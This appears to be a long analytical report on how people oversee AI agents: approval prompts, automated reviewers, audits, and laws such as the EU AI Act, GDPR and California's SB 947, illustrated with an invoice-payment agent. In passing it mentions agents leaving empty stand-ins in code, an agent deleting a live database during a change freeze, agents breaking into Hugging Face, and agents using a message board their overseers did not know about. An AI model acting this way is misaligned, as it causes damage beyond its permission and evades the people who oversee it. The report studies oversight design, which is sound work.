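The tests still missed 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the port but not after it. In one, the agents left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects use. The team has fixed all 19, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

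He estimates that the port cost $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. But few projects begin with a working original, a million checks and a supervisor who wrote the first version himself. The invoice firm, for example, has no test that shows whether a supplier really changed banks.

### Who directs AI research

Research rarely has such a clear test of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

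OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. This is weak evidence about who shapes the research, because OpenAI measured the fraction by volume of text, and one sentence suggesting an experiment can lead to days of coding.

Of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant steering. Some interventions may only have saved time, so the figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help. But it does show that researchers often did more than set a goal and wait for the result.

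Agents also do a large share of the work at Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to its essay *When AI builds itself*. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the part left to people is what Anthropic calls research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth solving.

Anthropic has since reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. That definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership"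 of research that models drive.

Both companies reported these figures themselves, and outsiders have found weaknesses in similar evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

### Why cost pushes people away from single actions

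The invoice firm's accountant costs $48 an hour, so approving 1,000 actions a day at 30 seconds each costs $400. If running the agent costs another $100 a day, approval makes up 80% of the total. If a cheaper model halves the running cost, approval's share rises to 89%, and cutting the accountant's time becomes the obvious way to save money.

Better oversight doesn't remove this pressure. An improved prompt might double the accountant's catch rate, but the bill stays at $400 if each decision still takes 30 seconds. It may rise, since the most informative display that Hossain and colleagues tested roughly doubled the time people took to decide. The extra catches could easily be worth the money for large payments, but almost never for opening emails and filing copies. A strategic partner who spends an hour a day reviewing results costs $48, however many actions the agent takes.

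Reviewing results can also become a bottleneck. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI itself, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it.

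Over the same period, the company's total volume of code changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The company moved much of the reviewing to software.

| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
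| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. But these measures can miss defects that take months to appear, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to complete after their first human review than the same developers' other changes. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than most firms should expect.

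Anthropic has the same problem. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck there.

A firm can also slow its agents to a rate its people can keep up with. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes code submissions from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. The invoice firm could similarly cap the agent's work at what the accountant can properly review. This protects the quality of human judgement but gives up some of the savings, and a competitor without a cap can charge less, at least until something goes wrong.

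### Good results from bad methods

A partner who sees only results will miss problems that the results don't measure. Suppose the invoice agent pays before anyone confirms delivery. For months, the partner sees punctual payments and record discounts. The losses appear only when the warehouse reports missing goods, and by then the agent may have paid hundreds of invoices this way. Sumner caught a similar problem, the empty stand-ins in the Bun port, because he was reading the agents' output as well as the test results.

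Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for AI companies. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They have to show that they thoroughly understand its design, what it does and how they produced it, but they don't have to explain the inner workings of a model that nobody understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. After repeated failures, the whole unit can be temporarily barred from releasing products.

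The proposed audits measure whether people can explain the work, which approval rates and test results don't. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the audits to make people more careful, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked a machine's work more. But they report no trial of the audits, and someone could learn to explain the work well without being able to spot what is wrong with it. The invoice firm could run a small version cheaply by having an auditor pick ten payments a month and ask the partner why each one went out when it did.

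### Goals that come from the agent

People do refuse agents' suggestions, including 39% of Claude Code's plans. But refusing a bad plan is easier than noticing that a better one is missing. Suppose the partner asks the invoice agent how to reduce late payments, and it suggests sending reminders, matching invoices overnight or paying small bills automatically. These are all sensible, but they all concern invoices because that is the data the agent has. The partner picks the best one and never considers buying from fewer suppliers.

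Agents can also shape how people judge the finished work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand code changes or guide their review. This helps people get more work done, and many also checked whether the AI's comments were valid. But a reviewer who starts from an AI summary will tend to focus on what the summary emphasizes.

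There is little direct evidence that agents narrow people's goals over time. The 400,000-session study records who made each planning decision, but not whether an earlier suggestion from Claude led the user to it. People can guard against this narrowing with little effort by writing down their goals and two or three possible approaches before asking the agent for suggestions.

### Where future judges come from

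Writing the invoice agent's rules and judging its results take knowledge that accountants gained mostly by processing invoices. If the agent takes over all the junior work, the firm may never hire the people who would have learned by doing that work.

In Anthropic's results, the largest gain in success came from moving beyond the novice level, which suggests that firms need people with at least a working knowledge of the task, even if they need few masters. Suppose the invoice firm has six experienced accountants who each stay for 30 years. It then needs a new one every five years on average. If training takes four years of real invoice work, the firm has to keep a trainee for four years out of every five.

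A firm can afford to train one accountant, but an agent could do the trainee's work for less, and the trainee may leave for a competitor once qualified. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training. If every firm does this, a shortage of experienced accountants appears only years later, when the current ones retire.

Informal training can shrink too. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but newcomers may lose a chance to hear how experienced colleagues think. Anthropic raised similar questions about mentorship and career development after studying its own staff.

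None of this shows that junior posts have to disappear. In a company study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by similar proportions for junior and senior engineers, which gives employers a reason to keep both. Juniors who direct agents may also see a wider range of problems than those who spend a year filing invoices. But they may not learn as much, because they can ask for a good result without knowing how to recognise a bad one. The firm can have trainees process some invoices by hand first, then compare their answers with the agent's.

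### Could people lose control without anyone taking it?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends these worries from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

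This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each firm or ministry that replaces people with AI can have a good reason for doing so, and one that refuses may fall behind. The changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that rely on AI may grow richer and use their money to influence the laws that would have restrained them. People could remain formally in charge while their decisions matter less and less.

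However, people don't need to work in an institution to control it. Shareholders own companies they have never worked for, and pensioners still vote after they stop working. If agents reliably follow their users' wishes, ordinary people could gain influence, because each could have an agent read the budgets, contracts and draft laws that only specialists read now. Societies can also reserve some decisions for people despite the drawbacks, as they already do with juries.

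This is a serious reply, but it relies on two conditions. First, governments have to keep enforcing ownership and voting rights even when they depend less on the people who hold those rights. Whether they will is a political question that no study of agents can settle. Second, people have to judge well enough to notice when an agent or institution stops serving them, and strategic partners risk losing that ability.

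The evidence from firms is more limited than either side's argument. As output grew at the company in He and colleagues' study, people reviewed more code changes in total but a smaller share of them. This fits the early steps of the disempowerment argument, but the company's managers could still have reversed the change by hiring reviewers or accepting fewer code changes. Reversing it becomes harder once nobody remembers how to do the work. The invoice firm can test for this by switching the agent off for a day and seeing whether its staff can still pay the suppliers.

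## What do law and accountability require of the human role?

Most arguments about overseeing agents concern how many mistakes people catch, but someone may want a human to decide even if that human catches no more than software would. Suppose the invoice agent marks a small supplier's bill as suspicious and withholds payment, so the supplier's owner can't pay her staff. She will want to explain her side to someone, learn why the firm hasn't paid, and know who is accountable if the firm is wrong.

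### Which of these need an approver?

A hearing can take place after the agent acts, so it doesn't require anyone to approve the action beforehand. A clerk who takes complaints the next morning can listen to the owner and release the payment, whereas an approver with 30 seconds per prompt never speaks to her. Rules and audits alone don't give her a hearing, because the policy architect wrote the rule before her case arose and an auditor may not see the case for months. A firm that governs its agent from a distance therefore also needs someone who hears appeals and can change the outcome.

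Reasons are easier to preserve under governance. "The invoice didn't match the order" is a reason the owner can check, and every supplier in her position gets the same one. An approver who clicked "deny" on a hunch may not have a reason to give. Giving reasons is harder when a model made the judgement, since its explanation may not describe what produced the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who don't know why a decision went against them can't challenge it. By that standard, a letter that says only "our system flagged a risk" doesn't give a reason, even if a person signs it.

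Governing agents from a distance also preserves accountability, but only if the firm decides in advance who is responsible. Otherwise, the person who wrote the rule, the manager who adopted it and the company that sold the agent can all blame one another. Real-time approval automatically identifies a person for each action.

Some people make a stronger argument from dignity. They think a decision such as a prison sentence or a dismissal should come from someone who understands what it means to the person receiving it, however accurate the software is. Rules and audits can't satisfy this demand, because the objection is to who decides. A judge who signs whatever the software recommends doesn't satisfy it either. The argument supports careful human decisions in a fairly small set of cases about people. It gives little support to a permission prompt for every action, because routine actions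 such as filing a PDF don't affect anyone's dignity.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. A stop button would probably fail the last requirement if it ended the conversation with the invoice agent but left its 5 p.m. payments scheduled.

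Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, in proportion to the risk. It requires them to approve each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

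The article also mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. Awareness is weak protection if, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, simple training doesn't remove the bias. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading that requires providers to show that overseers catch errors. No court has had to decide this, because the duties don't apply yet.

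The organisation that uses a system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of this is governance. Organisations may arrange their own staff as they like, but an employee who watches the system all day without the power to overrule it doesn't meet the oversight requirement.

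The Act also gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the organisation to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited effect because it covers only some systems and overlaps with an older right in data protection law.

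The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to begin applying in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

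Even then, these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. They probably would apply if the firm used the same agent to rank its accountants for dismissal.

### Human involvement in name only

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

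The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who changes nothing. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They wrote that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have ruled similarly. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what those staff knew or how qualified they were. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. The lender had made the final decision,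 but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

For agents, this means a person who clicks "allow" at the end doesn't necessarily turn an automated decision into a human one. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 significant decisions a day about individuals. At 30 seconds each, one person can approve them all in just over eight hours, but it may be hard to persuade a court that the review was real. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the company needs 21 reviewers. If instead it relies on one of the exceptions and 3% of people contest the decisions about them, one reviewer can hear all 30 cases in five hours. Hearing only those who object takes far less staff time, but it doesn't help people who don't realise the decision was wrong or don't know they can object.

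Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened the restriction for most kinds of data. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

### California's law on firing

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers from July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

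The law therefore requires a human check of each decision that rests mainly on software. The employee must also receive a written notice with a name or contact details for questions, and can request a description of the data about them. But the notice arrives with the decision, so the law doesn't guarantee a hearing beforehand. The check could also be too shallow to catch errors. If a warehouse scanner undercounts someone's work, a manager who only compares the productivity score with the scanner's records will find that they match.

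An employer may be able to avoid even this check by claiming that a manager's own judgement was the main basis for the decision. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives employers a reason to record what the reviewer looked at.

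The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour, it costs $48 at the rate of the invoice firm's accountant. An employer who cared only about this penalty would then save money by skipping reviews unless it expected to pay for more than about one in ten violations. Courts can add damages and legal fees, which strengthens the incentive to review. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts also let workers sue for damages, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The Act is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

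### Weapons, arrests and military code

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, though people often assume the US military does. Much of that judgement comes before any attack. Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three has to approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review.

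The directive also requires a weapon to end an attack or get further input from its operator if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming fire don't need the senior reviews, and neither do weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, even if the military ran them.

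Its central phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 US diplomats called the vagueness deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. The article describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's approval covers a search for each tank, or whether the commander would be responsible if that search led to an unlawful attack. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not last.

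Other US government rules do require human decisions. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive this and other requirements, if other laws allow it and the officer documents the reasons. The Pentagon's software rules, which took effect in September 2026, are closer to ordinary approval. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security, and developers remain fully accountable for the code.

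| Law or policy | Must a person approve each decision? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Does it govern the whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only biometric matches, with exceptions | Yes, while the system is in use | Yes, through monitoring, logs and incident reports |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must decide significant cases about individuals, unless an exception applies | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Mostly in other articles |
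| California SB 947 | Yes, for firing and discipline based mainly on software | The reviewer must be able to reject the output | Only by banning some uses |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, operators need clear ways to switch functions off | Yes, through testing and two senior reviews |

### Singapore's rules for agents

These laws mostly regulate decisions or systems, whatever technology is behind them. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The voluntary framework asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before it starts, make particular people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and prepare its users.

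Singapore's framework recommends human checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments. It also warns that approvers may trust an agent too readily, and asks organisations to audit whether their oversight works. The invoice firm could do this by occasionally planting a false bank-details request and recording whether the accountant stops it. Article 14 asks for overseers who know about automation bias, and this test would also measure whether they resist it.

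In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for banks and other financial firms. The guidelines explicitly cover AI agents and would make boards and senior managers responsible for AI risk. Firms would list their AI systems and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. An agent that makes payments without asking for approval would presumably rate high on reliance and so need stronger controls, but the firm could still decide that those controls need not include a person approving every payment.

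### Does requiring a human do any good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways the evidence shows they mostly can't. He argued that requiring such oversight then does harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green instead wants institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review and approve that case before the agency could adopt the system.

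By Green's standard, the invoice firm couldn't rely on having an accountant approve every payment until it had measured how many bad payments accountants stop. That seems right, and it would apply equally to an automated reviewer. But a review before adoption can't foresee every sequence of steps an agent might take, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want people to supervise agents as they run. Public approval also makes more sense for a welfare agency than for a private firm buying software. And if lawmakers drop oversight requirements before creating a replacement, people affected by a bad system will have neither. Green's argument supports demanding evidence that oversight works much better than it supports repealing the requirements.

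The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her description partly fits the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit in Arizona in 2018 by an Uber test car that was driving itself. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but it also faulted Uber's safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber had assigned Vasquez alone to watch a car that rarely needed intervention, the kind of job Bainbridge had called impossible 35 years earlier.

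The better response to Elish is to match blame to control, not to take people out of the loop. Vasquez did neglect her job, and a driver who fears no consequences may watch the road even less. The Pentagon's software rules only partly match blame to control. Making developers fully accountable stops them from blaming the AI, but it is unfair to a developer whose managers expect her to approve twice as many changes in the same time. Governance can produce crumple zones too, because a policy architect given one afternoon to write all the invoice agent's rules is just as convenient to blame.

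Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, blame much of the trouble on laws that add a person without specifying what that person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the machine, add a human who lacks that weakness, and expect the strengths of both. But the combination has problems of its own, such as inattention. The human might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, protect dignity, accept liability or slow things down. Each purpose requires different powers, so Crootof and colleagues want the law to choose the purpose and then regulate the person and machine together.

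This explains why the same accountant can satisfy one law and fail another. Someone who hears appeals needs time and authority but no stop button, while someone who handles emergencies needs a stop button and can't wait to hear both sides. The AI Act's stated purpose, reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, covers nearly everything a human might do. Listing every purpose in the law doesn't help much either, because one person may not be able to serve them all. Companies left to choose may pick the purpose that is easiest to meet. Still, an organisation that can't say what its approver is for can't tell whether the approver is doing the job.

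### Who answers for the wrong payment?

Suppose the invoice agent acts on the fraudulent email and sends $2,000 to the wrong account. The firm's obligations to outsiders are largely the same whether a person approved the payment or governed the agent from a distance. The firm usually still owes the real supplier, and it can't pass the debt to the agent, which isn't a legal person. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

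The firm might try to recover the money from the company that sold the agent, but software contracts commonly limit such claims. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software, and member countries must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a firm that lost money on a payment.

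A firm that traces a mistake internally will reach different people under the two designs. Under approval, the log shows the name of the accountant who clicked "allow", perhaps on the 613th prompt of the day. She is easy to find, but she had 30 seconds to decide and may never have seen the old account number. In a similar case that didn't involve AI, Peebles Media, a Scottish publisher, dismissed an employee who had sent about £193,000 to fraudsters posing as her boss, then sued her for the part the bank didn't refund. She won in 2019, after years of litigation.

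Under governance, attention shifts to whoever decided that the agent could change bank details without a phone call. A formula from American negligence law helps to judge that decision. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

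Courts rarely calculate this literally, but the same comparison decides when an agent should ask a person. If one bank-details request in 50 is fraudulent, a $12 phone call that catches 95% of frauds prevents an average loss of $38 per request, so skipping the call is careless. The call is worth making if at least one request in about 160 is fraudulent.

The policy architect could have required that call, while the accountant, with 999 other prompts to answer, could not have made a call for each one. It is therefore fairest to hold the people who designed the process more responsible, even though the accountant approved the payment. But the architect is accountable in practice only if the firm has recorded who wrote each rule, who accepted it and what they knew about fraud at the time. Without those records, the accountant's approval may be the only decision the firm can trace to a named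 person.

The supplier also needs someone to call when her money doesn't arrive. Neither the approval log nor the rulebook provides that, so the firm has to give her a contact who can correct the account number and pay her.

### Checks from outside the firm

The invoice firm can govern its own use of the agent, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or what went wrong in the developer's tests. It also sees so few cases of overreach that it would need 600 working days to collect enough to measure its automated reviewer's miss rate. An outside body that pooled the records of 100 similar firms would need six working days.

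An external auditor examines a developer's records and systems at intervals. These audits can fail if the auditor depends on the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron, whose accounts had hidden large debts, collapsed the next year. An AI company that chooses its auditor, pays it and decides what it can see creates the same problem. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, didn't cover how OpenAI's staff had responded.

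Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer and see its systems continuously. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at operating nuclear plants and limits how long each one stays so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The leaders handling the July alert did not know about the agents' message board, but an embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have. That knowledge would have helped only if the evaluator could also halt the test or warn someone outside the company.

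Laws have so far relied more on developers' own procedures. California already requires safety protocols for the largest AI models, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). An outsider can compare a written protocol with what happened. But OpenAI had responders, alerts and a way to stop its tests, and the tests still continued, so an evaluator would also have to examine how staff handled real warnings. Like METR's investigators, evaluators would need software to read most of what the agents write, and somebody would have to check that software too.

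## Which role suits which kind of action?

Most laws let a firm decide who checks an ordinary payment, and when. The firm can make a different choice for each of the agent's tasks. The invoice agent files copies, pays bills and changes bank details, and having a person check its work may help a lot with one of these tasks and not at all with another.

### Six features of an action

Six features matter most: how much harm the action could do, whether anyone can undo it, how soon it has to happen, how often it comes up, whether a competent person could judge it, and whether an independent check exists.

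Reversibility is the usual starting point. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo, with reading records near one end and moving funds near the other. On this scale alone, an agent that reads files unattended is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Hsu and colleagues also record how sensitive the data is, because reading the wrong file can do harm by itself. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise risk, adds how many people or organisations an action affects and whether anyone can intercept it.

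A firm can change some of these features. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a programming agent that deleted a live database in 2025 during a declared freeze on changes. The data survived only because the platform had kept a snapshot. The vendor then separated test data from live data and improved its rollback tools, so the same mistake would do less damage next time.

An independent check is harder to recognise, because two checkers can look separate and still fail on the same cases. Ghanem shows why with a standard result from software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the agent makes a mistake in a given situation and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The share of all actions that are mistakes and get through is then

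average of (*b* × *t*) = (average *b*) × (average *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*.

Suppose half the firm's invoices are typed and half are handwritten. The agent misreads 1% of the typed ones and 9% of the handwritten ones, and the checker misses 10% of the mistakes on typed invoices and 50% of those on handwritten ones. The averages are 5% and 30%, so a manager who assumed the agent's and checker's errors were independent would expect 1.5% of invoices to go wrong unnoticed. The real figure is 2.3%, because the checker also does worse on handwritten invoices.

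Ghanem would measure this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the checker fail independently. Here it is 46% divided by 30%, or about 1.5. He expects the ratio to be high when both are language models with similar training, and warns that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that they are independent. Software that compares an account number with a protected list doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it checks only the number.

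### Two rules, and cases they handle badly

Ghanem wrote his rule for software security, but most of it also applies to payments. He favours more autonomy when an action is reversible, when an independent check exists and someone has measured it, when the decision can't wait for a competent review, when high volume would turn review into rubber-stamping, and when delay helps an attacker. He permits full autonomy only if an action is easy to undo, low in harm, independently checkable and hard for an attacker to influence. If there is time, a person must approve any action that is very harmful or irreversible. People always decide whether to change the agent's requirements or limits, or replace its model.

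The table leaves out volume, which Ghanem names as a reason for autonomy. For example, a $30 payment for printer paper matches an order and could do little harm, but the firm can't reverse it and an outsider wrote the invoice. It therefore fails two of the four conditions for full autonomy, and since it can wait, the table requires a person to approve it. Hundreds of similar payments would also need approval, which produces the rubber-stamping that Ghanem warns about.

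Urgency causes the opposite problem. Ghanem's table lets an agent act within preset limits, even irreversibly, if the decision can't wait and an independent check exists. A fraudster can create that urgency by writing "pay within ten minutes or we cancel the order". Elsewhere Ghanem restricts such autonomy to reversible actions and says the agent should not be able to take urgent actions outside its limits. That rule is better for payments, and the firm should hold the money when an outsider sets the deadline.

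Another widely held principle is that agents should earn their autonomy. The firm requires human decisions at set points, chosen by each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxes these requirements only as the agent proves reliable. Cheng and Cheng suggest that an agent may be able to take actions safely on its own if people have repeatedly approved similar ones, and that it may need tighter limits if people often override it.

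This works well for filing and badly for large payments. If someone properly checks *n* actions and finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful therefore takes about 3,000 clean checks. The invoice agent takes that many actions in three days, but a firm that makes ten very large transfers a year would need 300 years. A clean record on small payments doesn't show that large ones are safe, because a fraudster may send honest small invoices for months before a false large one.

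Approvals are also poor evidence that an agent is reliable. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. A firm that counted those approvals as successes would give the agent more freedom because tired people had approved its dangerous commands. The agent's record has to consist of outcomes that someone checked afterwards.

### What different designs cost

Suppose 10 of the invoice agent's 1,000 daily actions are harmful, each costs the firm $2,000, and each human review costs $4. With no oversight, the firm loses $20,000 a day.

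If a person approves every action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, the reviews cost $4,000 and 8.64 harmful actions go through, costing $17,280. The total is $21,280, which is more than the firm would lose with no oversight.

Now suppose an automated reviewer catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, and a person hears each block. The reviewer stops 8.3 harmful actions and about 4 harmless ones, so the person has about 12 cases a day, costing $49. Another 1.7 harmful actions go through, costing $3,400. The total then depends on the person. If *r* is the share of correctly blocked actions that they release, the harm costs

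10 × $2,000 × (0.17 + 0.83*r*).

| Design | Reviews | Harm | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Person approves every action | $4,000 | $17,280 | $21,280 |
| Automated reviewer; person upholds every correct block | $49 | $3,400 | $3,449 |
| Automated reviewer; person releases 46% of correct blocks | $49 | $11,036 | $11,085 |
| Automated reviewer; person phones the supplier about each block | $147 | $4,230 | $4,377 |

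In the last row, a $12 call exposes 95% of the harmful requests. These calls triple the cost of the reviews, to $147, but save about $6,700 a day compared with a person who releases 46% of the correctly blocked requests. The firm should therefore spend its money on the dozen blocked cases.

Nobody measured these rates on invoices. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's paid testers reading commands, the 83% and 0.4% from programming sessions at Anthropic, and the 46% from Yan's participants, who supervised a simulated day of errands. The table also leaves out the cost of the software and of late payments.

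Mixing the settings exaggerates the cost gap between full approval and the automated reviewer with a lenient person. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when every action needed their approval. At that rate, full approval would cost $12,080 a day, only about $1,000 more than the other design. If each approval took 30 seconds and cost $0.40, full approval would cost $8,480 and be the cheaper of the two. But Yan's participants made only 18 decisions each, and it is doubtful that anyone could keep blocking at that rate over 1,000. At $4 a review, full approval would still cost more than the automated reviewer whose correct blocks stand, because the reviews alone exceed that design's total cost.

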